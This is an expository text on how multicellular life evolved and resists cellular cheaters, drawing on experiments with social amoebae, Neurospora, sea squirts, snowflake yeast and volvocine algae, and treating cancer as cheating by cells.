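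Suppose instead that N unrelated cells join to form a body, and that each gives rise to an equal share of the body's cells. Two cells picked at random have a 1/N chance of descending from the same founder. Their relatedness is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so the average is 1/N. Average relatedness is therefore 0.5 with two founders and 0.1 with ten. If the shares are unequal, it is the sum of their squares, so two founders with 90 and 10 per cent of the cells give 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82.

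### How mutation builds up and the bottleneck resets it

A clone doesn't stay perfectly uniform as it grows. Suppose that one cell division in a million produces a cheater. After 40 rounds of division, enough to make about a trillion cells, about 40 cells in a million will be cheaters if they divide at the normal rate. If cheaters leave 10 per cent more descendants in each round, those that arose early multiply, and their share becomes

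(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1³⁹)/1,000,000,

or about one cell in 2,300.

If each body in the next generation starts from one random cell, about one body in 2,300 will consist entirely of cheaters, which will have no normal cells to exploit. If those bodies fail to reproduce, the cheaters lose everything they gained, and in the next generation their share again reaches only about one in 2,300. But if the next generation starts from a thorough mixture of cells, the cheaters keep their gains and make up about 2 per cent of cells after the second period of growth and nearly half after the third.

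As with mitochondria, a narrower bottleneck makes offspring differ more in their share of mutants. With a single founding cell, every offspring starts with either all mutant cells or none. Some organisms start from larger groups of cells, including plants that grow from tubers and runners (Inglis, Ryu and colleagues, 2017, *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*). The cells in a tuber are nearly identical genetically, but a new plant can still inherit a mixture of normal and mutant cells from the tuber.

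### Social amoebae passed on in mixed groups

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of amoebae gather into a slug, which crawls towards heat and light and then turns into a fruiting body. About 20 per cent of the cells die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores at the top. If other clones built the stalk, a clone that put no cells into it could turn all its cells into spores instead of 80 per cent, producing a quarter more spores.

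In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues reported an experiment that gave such cheaters a chance to spread. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. Kuzdzal-Fick's team started 24 lines from a single isolate. In each round they spread a million well-mixed spores on a plate, let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies, and collected the new spores. A new mutant therefore usually had normal cells around it.

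After 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor, contributing more than their share of the spores when mixed with it. Slides by Joan Strassmann, who helped lead the research, give the number of cheating lines as 18. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies on their own, and in one line 69 per cent could not. When these clones were mixed with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as their share of the mixture rose.

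Non-fruiting mutants probably spread by cheating during the multicellular stage. Walker and colleagues found 15 different mutations in *grlG*, a gene that earlier work had linked to feeding, so they tested whether the mutants had spread simply because they were better at eating bacteria. In a parallel experiment where the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage, non-fruiting mutants hardly increased.

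To measure how often such mutants arise, the laboratory took 90 lines through almost a thousand generations, repeatedly restarting each from one randomly chosen amoeba, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*. No line lost the ability to form fruiting bodies in roughly 90,000 opportunities, so the mutation rate is probably below 1 in 30,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that amoebae descended from one cell could divide for at least 100 generations before cheating became a problem. A hundred doublings would produce about 10³⁰ cells, far more than any animal has. But animals replace worn-out cells, so their cells keep dividing long after the body stops growing.

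Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains of amoebae and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. One strain took over at high relatedness and three predominated at low relatedness, but the strains' ability to cheat did not explain which ones won. Wild strains differ in many other ways, so this is a poorer test of cheating than one using lines that all start from one clone.

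Inglis and colleagues separated two processes that can raise relatedness. They started with 1 per cent cheaters and either let the amoebae grow outwards from the centre of a plate or spread them evenly across it. They then took spores for the next plate from either one place or 16. When the amoebae grew from the centre, cheaters did not spread if the spores came from one place, but increased more than in any other treatment if the spores came from 16, even though relatedness should have been intermediate. The cheaters also grew faster, so they took over the expanding edge of the colony. High relatedness during growth therefore gives little protection against fast-growing mutants if the next generation starts from a mixture of cells.

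### A fungus with and without fusion

Kuzdzal-Fick's experiment had no matching lines at high relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) compared low and high relatedness in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, using the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. Its colonies are networks of filaments that can fuse with each other, and nuclei move through them, so the nuclei correspond to the cells of an animal.

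The researchers kept eight lines of an ordinary strain, whose young colonies fused into one, and eight of a mutant strain that could not fuse. Every three or four days they moved 1 per cent of the spores to fresh medium. Both strains passed through single-celled spores at every transfer, but in the ordinary strain fusion then mixed the descendants of different spores. The bottleneck protects cooperation only if the descendants of different spores stay apart afterwards.

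After 31 transfers (about 205 generations), spore yield had not changed significantly in the lines that could not fuse. It had fallen in all eight lines that could fuse, to an average of about a third of the ancestor's yield. All eight contained types that produced few spores when grown alone, and most of these types gained an advantage when mixed with the ancestor. They made up 15 to 87 per cent of the spores, averaging 39 per cent. They gained mainly by reducing the ancestor's yield, and very little by producing more spores themselves.

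The ordinary and mutant strains might have differed in more than their ability to fuse, so Bastiaans and colleagues tested two of the cheaters against a strain with which they could not successfully fuse. The cheaters' advantage disappeared, but they still did better than expected, given that alone they produced about 64 and 7 times fewer spores than the ancestor. They may have lived partly on enzymes or cell contents that leaked from their neighbours.

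Some lines with high relatedness also contained apparent cheaters. Three of the eight lines that could not fuse contained low-yield types, at 4, 12 and 48 per cent. Ten transfers later, these shares had risen to 10, 28 and 53 per cent. The evidence for their lower yield is weaker, because the difference was significant only in the less strict of two statistical tests. Bastiaans and colleagues did not test whether these types had an advantage in competition.

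Over the same ten transfers, the cheaters' share fell in six of the eight lines that could fuse and reached 100 per cent in one. In one of those six, cheaters had an advantage only when they were rare. Cheaters in *Dictyostelium* may face a similar limit. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater* reports that cheaters which cannot fruit alone burden the mixed fruiting bodies they join, which should work against them even when relatedness is low.

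### Clonal and aggregating groups

In *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) compared 168 species to look for the effect of relatedness over much longer periods. In 149 of them, cells stay with their parent cell after division, as in laboratory snowflake yeast, so the groups are clonal. In the other 19, separate cells come together and may be unrelated.

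Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups had become obligately multicellular, meaning they could complete their life cycle only as a multicellular organism. None of the five aggregating lineages had. If the way groups form made no difference, the chance that all nine were clonal would be about 0.9 per cent. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types as aggregating species and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups were about 100 times larger and contained about three times the proportion of sterile cells, but neither difference was statistically significant.

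The association is strong, but relatedness may not fully explain it. Fisher and colleagues note that relatedness in aggregating species can be as high as 0.98. At that level, Hamilton's rule requires the benefit of helping to be at least 1.02 (1/0.98) times its cost, whereas in a clone the benefit need only equal the cost. Such a small difference seems unlikely to keep a lineage from becoming obligately multicellular. Relatedness may have been lower in the past, or may be lower in aggregating species where nobody has measured it.

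Starting from one cell may also make it easier for cells to coordinate their development. Fisher and colleagues reply that this is a mechanism and does not compete with relatedness as an explanation of what selection favours. But better coordination could increase the benefit of helping, B, and so change what selection favours. Their comparison cannot separate the effects of relatedness and coordination, because nearly all the clonal species also have a single-cell stage.

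### Sea squirts that take over their partners' reproduction

*Botryllus schlosseri* is a sea squirt that lives in colonies of small bodies connected by blood vessels. Each week every body buds off replacements. Germline stem cells, which make eggs and sperm, travel through the blood to the new buds, as Fentress and De Tomaso (2023) explain in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*. When two colonies grow into contact, their vessels may join, and germline stem cells from one can then move into the other.

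In some pairs, one colony's stem cells come to produce all the eggs and sperm in both colonies. The losing colony still builds and feeds bodies, but they carry only its partner's gametes. The same genotypes win repeatedly, their offspring inherit the ability, and the takeover can last for years after the colonies separate. Fentress and De Tomaso saw complete takeover in 15 per cent of the fusible pairs they tested. Winners' stem cells also migrated faster in laboratory tests, which may help them reach new buds first.

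A colony can even reproduce after losing its body. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* describes fused pairs in which one partner breaks down and absorbs the other, yet the absorbed partner's germ cells survive and take over the gonads.

A single gene region, *fuhc*, limits the damage because two colonies fuse only if they share at least one of its many alleles. If two parents have four different alleles between them, any two of their offspring have a 1/2 × 1/2 chance of sharing none, so three quarters of sibling pairs can fuse. If there are 100 equally common alleles and each colony has two different ones, only about 4 per cent of unrelated pairs could fuse. A losing colony is therefore likely to lose to a relative, which passes on some of the same gene variants.

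### Selfish mutations in the testis

Germ cells compete even in a body that never fuses with another. In human testes, stem cells divide throughout adult life to replace themselves and to produce sperm. If a mutation helps a stem cell outgrow its neighbours, a growing share of the sperm will carry it.

In *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* (2025), Neville, Lawson and colleagues looked for such mutations in 81 sperm samples from men aged 24 to 75. They compared mutations that change proteins with silent mutations, which should not affect a cell's success. After correction for mutation rates, a ratio of 1 between the protein-changing and silent mutations would mean no selection. In the 38 samples in which they read all protein-coding genes, the ratio was 1.07, so about 6.5 per cent (0.07/1.07) of the protein-changing substitutions had given stem cells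 an advantage.

The researchers identified 40 genes in which selection favoured mutations. Many of these genes are also involved in cancer. They estimate that 3 to 5 per cent of sperm from middle-aged and older men carry a disease-causing mutation, and that selection in the testis makes known disease-causing mutations two to three times as common as they would otherwise be. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* estimates that the share of sperm with a known selfish mutation of this kind rises from 0.35 per cent at age 30 to 2.0 per cent at age 60.

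The next bottleneck puts the mutation into every cell of the child. Certain mutations in the gene *SMAD4*, for example, cause a developmental disorder called Myhre syndrome. *SMAD4 mutations causing Myhre syndrome are under positive selection* found that the mutation came from the father in all 16 families where the researchers could trace it. Fathers of affected children were on average 6.3 years older than other fathers. A mutation that seriously harms children will not last for many generations, however much it spreads in the testis. But the bottleneck does not protect against a mutation that helps stem cells multiply and does little harm to the child. Four of the genes found by Neville and colleagues have unusually many disabling variants in healthy people, possibly for this reason.

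### Did the germ line separate early to prevent cheating?

In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), the biologist Leo Buss argued that animals evolved early separation of the germ line to limit competition between cells. Animal cells can move, so a mutant cell might otherwise leave its tissue and enter the gonads. If the body sets aside its germ cells early, mutant cells that arise later in other tissues leave no descendants in the next generation, however fast they multiply.

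In the earlier example, cheaters with a 10 per cent advantage per round make up about 16 cells in a million after ten rounds and 443 after 40. Separating the germ line after the tenth round would therefore reduce their share in it about 28-fold, provided that the germ cells then stopped dividing. Cells that make sperm keep dividing, so competition continues among them. *Botryllus* also sets aside its germ cells early in the embryo, but this does not prevent takeover, because the cells remain mobile and keep renewing themselves.

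Animals do not need to separate their germ cells early to have a stable body. Sponges, hydroids and flatworms make germ cells from general-purpose stem cells throughout life. Plants also lack early separation, since they form flowers from tissue that has already been producing stems and leaves. Buss's defenders can answer that plant cells have rigid walls and cannot move, so a mutant usually stays in one branch. That answer does not work for sponges, hydroids and flatworms, because their cells do move.

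Early separation of the germ line may also have evolved for another reason, such as protecting eggs and sperm from ordinary harmful mutations. Neville and colleagues found that blood accumulated on average 7.6 times as many substitutions per base pair each year as sperm did, but slower division or better DNA repair in the germ line could explain this difference without early separation. Buss's explanation remains plausible for animals with mobile cells, but the single-cell bottleneck is far more widespread and can remove harmful cheaters whether or not the germ line separates early.

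### Shared fate by common descent

A liver cell has no descendants in the next generation, but the body's eggs and sperm carry copies of its genes. It therefore shares the fate of those eggs and sperm almost completely. A *Dictyostelium* amoeba is more independent, since it can live and divide alone for many generations while food lasts.

The sacrifice of body cells cannot be reciprocal, even though they may have the same neighbours for years. An amoeba that dies in the stalk has no later round in which another cell could help it in return, so δ in the repeated game is zero. A skin cell lives for a while and receives food and oxygen from other cells, but they cannot give it offspring of its own.

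The recognition systems of *Botryllus* and *Neurospora* respond to a partner's genes, not to its past behavior. A sea squirt that has taken over one partner can still fuse with the next if they share a *fuhc* allele. Refusing to fuse protects a colony's own germ cells, but the colony gives up the larger size that fusion would bring. Such recognition is closer to partner choice than to policing, although it selects relatives rather than proven cooperators.

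The bottleneck is not policing, because no cell acts against another. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that the single-cell stage may at first have been useful for dispersal. If so, its effect on cheaters began as a by-product.

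## Multicellular life evolved in the laboratory and in volvocine algae

Biologists have watched multicellular groups evolve from single cells in the laboratory, so they can check whether a single-cell bottleneck evolves as a defence against cheaters or exists before cheating becomes a problem. According to Ratcliff's *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity* (2026), multicellularity has evolved at least 45 times among organisms whose cells have a nucleus. In laboratory experiments with yeast, algae and other microbes, groups appear within 100 to 750 generations.

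### Selecting yeast that sink

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, normally lives as single cells. A mother cell grows a bud, the bud becomes a daughter cell, and enzymes dissolve the wall between them. William Ratcliff and his colleagues started ten populations from one single-celled strain. Each day they grew the yeast in liquid, let it settle, and moved only the fastest-sinking part to fresh medium. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so any mutant that formed clusters had a large advantage. Within 60 daily transfers, clusters had displaced single cells in all ten populations. The researchers named them snowflake yeast, after their branching shape.

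Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, traced the clusters to the gene *ACE2*, which controls the enzymes that separate daughter cells from their mothers. Five of the ten populations had mutations that altered or shortened the protein it encodes. The single-celled ancestor formed snowflakes when the researchers deleted both copies of the gene, and an evolved snowflake strain became single-celled again when they gave it one working copy. Losing this one gene is therefore enough to make clusters, although the other five populations may have evolved them in another way.

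The clusters also need no new gene to reproduce. As a cluster grows, its cells press against each other until a link between two of them snaps. A branch then breaks off and grows into a new cluster.

A distant relative, the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, responds in the same way. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, researchers let cultures stand for seven minutes each day and kept the bottom 6.7 per cent. All ten populations contained clusters by the tenth round. In *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution*, Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024) attribute the clusters to mutations in *ACE2* or a second gene, *AIM44*, even though the two yeasts separated more than 100 million years ago.

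### How branching creates a bottleneck

Every new cell in a snowflake stays attached to its mother, so the cluster has the shape of a family tree. If all cells divide at the same rate, then after d doublings the number of cells x links away from the oldest cell is

d!/[x!(d − x)!].

After four doublings, the cluster has 16 cells. Four cells are one link away from the oldest cell, six are two links away, four are three links away and one is four links away. Each of the oldest cell's four daughters starts a branch, and the branches contain eight, four, two and one cells.

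Fifteen links hold these 16 cells together. Breaking any link releases a branch whose cells all descend from the cell at its base. A fragment of eight cells has therefore passed through a single-cell bottleneck, as an animal that grows from a fertilized egg has.

If the oldest cell's first daughter carries a mutation, half of the 16 cells are mutants. When one link breaks at random, the fragment consists only of mutants in 8 of 15 cases and only of normal cells in the other 7. Ratcliff and colleagues compared this with a clump of 16 loose cells, half of them mutants, that releases any combination of up to eight cells. Only 0.6 per cent of the clump's possible fragments consist entirely of mutants, and almost all the rest are mixed.

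This sorting isolates cheaters and also helps a mutation that makes cells larger. Large cells make a cluster sink faster, but a single large cell among many small ones hardly changes the cluster's speed. The mutation has its full advantage only once every cell in the cluster carries it.

Some fragments still contain both normal and mutant cells, for example when a mutation arises near the tip of a branch and the branch breaks off at its base. In the model of Ratcliff and colleagues, separating the two kinds of cell then takes several rounds. Each time a cluster loses a branch of normal cells, the mutants' share of the remaining cells rises, and so does the chance that the next branch to break off will contain only mutants.

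This sorting requires no policing. Ratcliff and colleagues consider policing less effective and less durable than a single-cell bottleneck. They point to the social amoebae and the myxobacteria, a group of bacteria, which both form groups without such a bottleneck and have stayed fairly simple for more than 400 million and 650 million years respectively. This is suggestive, but these are only two groups, and something else may have kept them simple.

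Selection also needs heritable differences between clusters. Ratcliff and colleagues measured the size at which clusters reproduce and found that genetic differences accounted for 84 per cent of the variation. In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, the figure for six comparable traits ranges from 20 to 75 per cent. Cluster size in yeast is heritable because it depends on the size, shape and stickiness of the cells, which a clone's clusters share, and not because anything had evolved to make it heritable.

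### Free riders and sticky cells

The geometry controls only mutants that arise inside a cluster. In *K. lactis*, single-celled strains evolved alongside the snowflakes and persisted. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes one that grows faster than the snowflakes and avoids sinking slowly by attaching itself to them. Breaking the cluster into branches does not control this strain, because it is a separate lineage that joins from outside.

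Clonal growth isn't necessary for a quick response to selection for fast settling either. In a 24-week experiment, *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared snowflakes with floc yeast, whose separate cells stick together as they sink. The settling speed of floc rose 12-fold and that of snowflakes only 1.3-fold, possibly because a stickier floc cell is itself more likely to get into a large clump, so selection on cells and on clumps favours the same trait. A trait that benefits the group at the expense of the cell would be a harder test for aggregating groups.

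### Thousands of generations of selection for size

In 2018, Ratcliff's group began a much longer experiment with 15 populations of snowflake yeast, all descended from a strain without *ACE2*. Five populations grew without using oxygen, five had to use it, and five could do either. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) covers the first 600 daily rounds of growth and settling, or about 3,000 generations.

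All five populations that did not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. The clusters' average radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, an increase in volume of about 20,000 times, and the number of cells in an average cluster rose from about 100 to 450,000. The other ten populations stayed microscopic and became only about six times larger. Oxygen was scarce in the medium and barely reached the inside of a large cluster, so in yeast that used oxygen, a smaller share of the cells could get it as the cluster grew.

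The large clusters depend on elongated cells, which became about 2.7 times as long as they were wide, up from 1.2 times at the start. Long cells pack less tightly, which at first reduced the pressure that breaks the links between cells. Later the branches became so entangled that they held together even after links had snapped. The material became more than 10,000 times tougher, going from weaker than gelatin to about as strong and tough as wood.

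Entanglement also weakens the bottleneck. Bozdag and colleagues labelled one evolved strain with either a green or a red fluorescent protein and grew the two versions together. In shaken liquid, all 70 clusters examined had a single colour. They then grew the yeast densely on a solid surface for two days before returning it to liquid for two rounds of growth and settling. After this, 31 of 101 clusters contained branches of both colours, compared with 1 of 110 clusters of the ancestral strain. The two colours were otherwise the same strain, so mixing them could not cause conflict. But unrelated strains could become entangled in the same way, so the larger body is less reliably clonal than the small one it evolved from.

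Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, followed ten of the populations for 1,000 rounds, or about 5,000 generations. The ancestor had two sets of chromosomes. Within 50 days, yeast with four sets had become the most common type in all ten populations, and it stayed the most common for the next 950 days. This surprised the researchers, because yeast with four sets usually returns to two within a few hundred generations.

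Extra chromosomes make yeast cells larger and longer, which makes their clusters larger. Tong and colleagues tested whether this was why the duplication spread. They engineered a strain with four sets of chromosomes and mixed it with one that had two. Over three days of selection for fast settling, the four-set strain's share rose from 53 to 82 per cent. They also grew evolved yeast for about 500 generations on solid medium, which favours small clusters. Of 40 populations, 22 lost chromosomes, and nine of these returned to roughly the original two sets. The duplication therefore lasted because the researchers kept selecting for size.

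### Is cell death in the clusters an adaptation?

As the clusters in Ratcliff's first experiment became larger, more of their cells died by apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of a cell. Ratcliff and colleagues interpret this as an adaptation of the cluster. A large cluster sinks fast, but its inner cells get little food, so it grows slowly. A dead cell makes a weak point where a branch can break off. With more dead cells, a cluster would produce more offspring, each smaller and faster-growing. On this view, the dying cells are altruists whose near-identical relatives benefit.

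In 2015 Salva Duran-Nebreda and Ricard Solé proposed a simpler explanation, that waste builds up inside large clusters and poisons the cells. Jennifer Pentz, Bradford Taylor and Ratcliff tested this in 2016 by giving evolved snowflakes a working *ACE2* gene, which made the cells live singly. The cells still died at about the same rate as they had in clusters, so trapped waste cannot be the main cause.

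Their result makes it likely that the higher death rate is inherited, but it doesn't show that selection favoured it for its effect on the cluster. The higher rate could be a side effect of a mutation that was useful for another reason. Clusters also break up without dead cells, since crowding alone can snap their links. Competing strains that differ only in how often their cells die would give better evidence, as in the competition between yeast with two and four sets of chromosomes. Until that is done, it is safer to call the cell death a possible adaptation.

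### Algae under settling selection and predation

*Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single-celled green alga that swims with two flagella. Ratcliff's group put ten populations of it through settling selection and reported in 2013 that clusters had evolved in one of them after 73 rounds. When these clusters reach fresh medium, their cells become mobile and swim away one by one, and each grows into a new cluster. The clusters do not reproduce by breaking into branches.

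The alga thus evolved a single-cell bottleneck almost as soon as it became multicellular, before any sign of conflict between its cells. The researchers calculated that a cluster produces the most offspring by releasing single cells, so selection would favor the bottleneck even if cheaters never arose. This supports the idea that the bottleneck's effect on cheaters can begin as a by-product, although the evidence comes from one population. The bottleneck also required little new, because the alga's ancestors already swam as single cells.

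Predators can select for groups without a centrifuge or settling tube. In 2019 Matthew Herron and colleagues reported that two of five *C. reinhardtii* populations evolved multicellular groups within about 750 generations of living with *Paramecium*, a single-celled predator that swallows small prey whole. Control populations without the predator did not. The groups survived predation better than single cells. They differed in how many cells they contained and in the size of the offspring they released, so one kind of selection can lead to several life cycles.

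Viscous seawater is another possible natural cause of multicellularity. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, Halling, Goodson and colleagues (2026) consider the ice ages of more than 600 million years ago, when the cold more than tripled the viscosity of the sea. A single cell would have had trouble swimming and taking up food, but a larger group that swam together might have managed better. As their title indicates, high viscosity favoured swimming groups in their experiment.

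### From *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*

*Chlamydomonas* belongs to the volvocine algae, a group whose living species range from single cells to spheres of several thousand cells. *Tetrabaena* has four cells, *Gonium* is a flat plate of usually 8 or 16, *Pandorina* is a ball of about 16, and *Eudorina* is a hollow-looking sphere of about 32. In these four genera, every cell eventually reproduces. *Pleodorina* has up to 128 cells, and some of the cells at the front never reproduce. In *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 small body cells swim and about 16 large germ cells produce the next generation.

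This series began with an unusual way of dividing. A *Chlamydomonas* cell grows to several times its original size and then divides a few times in quick succession, producing 4, 8 or 16 daughters inside the mother's cell wall. Normally the daughters hatch and swim off separately. If they stay together, they form a colony whose cells all descend from one cell, so volvocine colonies have been clonal from the beginning, like snowflake yeast but for a different reason.

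In 2005 the biologist David Kirk set out in twelve steps the changes needed to get from a single-celled ancestor to *Volvox*. Early on, daughter cells no longer fully separate, and they turn their flagella so that they all beat in the same direction. Parts of their cell walls become a shared jelly. Further changes raise the number of cells, turn the young colony inside out so that its flagella point outwards, and expand the jelly. The last changes produce sterile cells and the unequal divisions that separate small body cells from large germ cells.

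However, the living species are not one another's ancestors. Genetic comparisons indicate that some of these steps occurred more than once and that some lineages reversed them. The name *Volvox* covers several lineages that became large independently. The sequence is good evidence that each stage can work as an organism, but weaker evidence of the order in which any one lineage passed through the stages.

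### When it pays for some cells to become sterile

Swimming and reproduction conflict in these algae. A cell uses the structures at the base of its flagella when it divides, so it cannot keep swimming through a long series of divisions. The more cells a colony's offspring will have, the longer the parent would be unable to swim, and a colony that stops swimming sinks away from the light.

Richard Michod, an evolutionary biologist, analysed such conflicts by treating the fitness of a group as its total survival multiplied by its total reproduction. Take two cells that can each spend their effort on swimming, which keeps the group alive, or on reproduction. If half the effort gives half the result, two cells that each do both jobs have a group fitness of

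(0.5 + 0.5)(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

Two specialists also have (1 + 0)(0 + 1) = 1, so they gain nothing by specializing. If half the effort gives only 0.4 of the result, because switching between jobs wastes time, two generalists have 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and do worse than specialists. If half the effort gives 0.6, generalists have 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 and do better. Biologists call the case that favours specialists a convex trade-off. In 2021 Joana Bernardes and colleagues reported that *C. reinhardtii* had evolved such a trade-off between survival and reproduction after about 500 generations with a predator.

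*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) cites a finding that sparse networks, in which each cell exchanges benefits with only a few neighbours, favour the division of cells into reproductive and non-reproductive types. Branching clusters such as snowflakes have such networks.

The arithmetic gives the fitness of the group, but the sterile swimmer has no offspring of its own, so by Hamilton's rule its sterility can spread only if the two cells are related. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reviews supporting experiments with engineered yeast strains that have two types of cell. Growing as clusters made their division of labour less vulnerable to cheaters.

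### The gene *regA*

In *V. carteri*, the sterility of the body cells depends on the gene *regA*. The gene becomes active in the small cells after the embryo finishes dividing, and its protein switches off other genes. Kirk and colleagues proposed that these include genes needed to build chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that capture light. Without more chloroplasts, a body cell cannot grow large enough to divide.

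In mutants without a working *regA*, the body cells at first develop normally and swim. Then they grow, lose their flagella, turn into germ cells and divide to form new individuals. So a *Volvox* body cell still has everything it needs to reproduce, and one gene stops it from doing so. The mutants survive in laboratory tubes, but the colony stops swimming as its body cells lose their flagella, and in a pond it would tend to sink out of the light.

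Like a successful cheater, a mutant body cell that regenerates leaves offspring it would not otherwise have had, but it benefits from a normal body for only one round of reproduction. Each of its offspring grows from a single cell and inherits the mutation, so all of their body cells regenerate too, which leaves them with defective bodies.

*regA* evolved from a gene in single-celled organisms. In 2006 Aurora Nedelcu and Michod identified a related gene in *C. reinhardtii* that becomes active when the alga is short of light or nutrients. Nedelcu's group later found that mutants without this gene cope poorly with such shortages. Delaying growth and division until conditions improve helps a single cell survive to reproduce later. In *Volvox*, *regA* turns on because a cell is small when the embryo finishes dividing, rather than because of a shortage, and the delay becomes permanent.

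Ratcliff sees this as an example of a common pattern in which new multicellular organisms reuse a cell's responses to its environment to make different types of cell. Such reuse makes the first sterile cells much easier to explain, because the ancestor already had a mechanism for stopping reproduction and selection only had to change when it was triggered. But that mechanism is unlikely to be enough on its own to produce sterile cells, since some volvocine species without them also have genes related to *regA*.

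### Where the shared fate comes from

A body cell in *V. carteri* can reproduce only through the germ cells of its colony, unless it loses *regA*. A yeast cell is much less dependent on its cluster, since its ancestors lived alone and one working copy of *ACE2* is enough to make its descendants do so again. In these experiments, the daily transfer is the main thing tying it to its cluster, because all the cells in a cluster sink together and the researchers discard those that sink too slowly.

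Without settling selection, six populations of *S. cerevisiae* in *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* produced no clusters in 19 days, although a few clusters did appear in *K. lactis*. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that settling selection is a convenient way to select for size and does not copy any particular pressure in nature. The experiments therefore test what happens when large groups have an advantage, but not how often they have one outside the laboratory.

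Natural conditions other than predators and viscosity might also favour clusters. Yeast cells digest sucrose outside their walls and lose much of the sugar to the water, so when sucrose is scarce, cells in a cluster can feed on what their neighbours lose. Ratcliff suggests that floods which periodically disperse cells could give groups a rudimentary life cycle, much as the daily transfer does. Clusters could even spread without being useful. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, from 2026, reports that snowflakes outcompeted single cells even without selection for fast settling when both lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps to start cell division. The researchers suggest that multicellularity may sometimes spread as a by-product of selection on something else.

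Cells in a snowflake or a *Volvox* also keep the same neighbours throughout their lives in the group, but they do not reciprocate, and nothing in either system records which cells have cooperated. A snowflake cell stays attached, whatever its neighbours have done, because it lacks the enzymes to separate, and a *Volvox* cell becomes sterile because it is small.

There is no policing either. *regA* acts inside the cell that carries it, so the cell that gives up reproduction restrains itself, and its relatives in the germ line benefit. If cell death in snowflake yeast is an adaptation, it works in the same way. Researchers do punish groups full of cheaters when they discard slow-sinking clusters, but that punishment comes from outside the yeast.

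Cooperation can therefore begin without policing in a small clonal body, but these organisms are poorly suited to testing whether it can last without policing in a large one. A yeast cluster of 450,000 cells takes about 19 rounds of doubling to grow from a single cell, and it soon breaks up into new clusters. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, which takes about 45 rounds, not counting cell replacement.

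## Cancer as cheating by cells

Because an adult body keeps replacing its cells, a mutant cell that multiplies when it shouldn't can arise at any age. Its descendants may form a tumour, an abnormal mass of cells. Doctors call the tumour cancer once its cells invade surrounding tissue or spread to other organs.

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation that a complex body needs. Cheating here means breaking shared rules, including genetically encoded ones, in a way that gives the cell an advantage over other cells.

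| Kind of cooperation | In a healthy body | In cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled division | Most cells divide rarely or only when the tissue needs them | Cells keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Damaged and surplus cells destroy themselves | Such cells survive |
| Division of labour | Cells mature into specialized types | Cells stay immature or lose their specialization |
| Sharing of resources | Blood vessels supply all the tissues | Tumours make new vessels grow towards them and take more than their share |
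| Upkeep of the environment | Cells maintain the protein scaffolding around them, and the body clears their waste | Tumours break down the scaffolding and acidify their surroundings |

Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae, and found failures in the division of labour in every form of multicellular life. Much of this evidence is indirect. In brittle stars, for example, they inferred cheating because pigment cells in 7 of 95 animals divided rapidly and looked immature. Disordered tissue shows that cooperation has failed, but not that the disordered cells gained an advantage over their neighbours.

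In *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025) add a sixth kind of cooperation, staying close together, which cancer cells abandon when they spread. Some of these cells then cooperate with each other by breaking away in clusters, which are associated with a greater ability to found new tumours.

Staying together also rules out leaving as a defence against cheaters. In the computer simulations that Aktipis describes in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, cooperators did well just by leaving groups with too many defectors. A cell in the gut lining cannot leave its neighbours, so a body has to deal with cheaters where they are.

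### How a damaged cell stops itself

The first defence is inside the mutant cell. Enzymes check the cell's DNA for damage, and a protein called p53, encoded by the gene *TP53*, triggers the response. Normally a second protein, MDM2, marks p53 for destruction almost as fast as the cell makes it. When DNA breaks, these enzymes alter p53 so that it escapes MDM2 and accumulates. It then switches on genes that stop the cell from dividing, which allows time for repair. If the damage is too great, p53 can trigger apoptosis. Proteins that p53 controls make holes in the outer membranes of the mitochondria, and the contents that leak out activate enzymes that take the cell apart.

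Abnormally strong growth signals can set off the same response, so a mutation that makes a cell divide too much may also kill it. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement, because the cell that would gain from cheating also carries out the suppression. Their second example is mammalian blood stem cells, in which many tumour-promoting mutations also make the cells more likely to mature into a type that no longer divides, which removes the mutants from the stem cell population.

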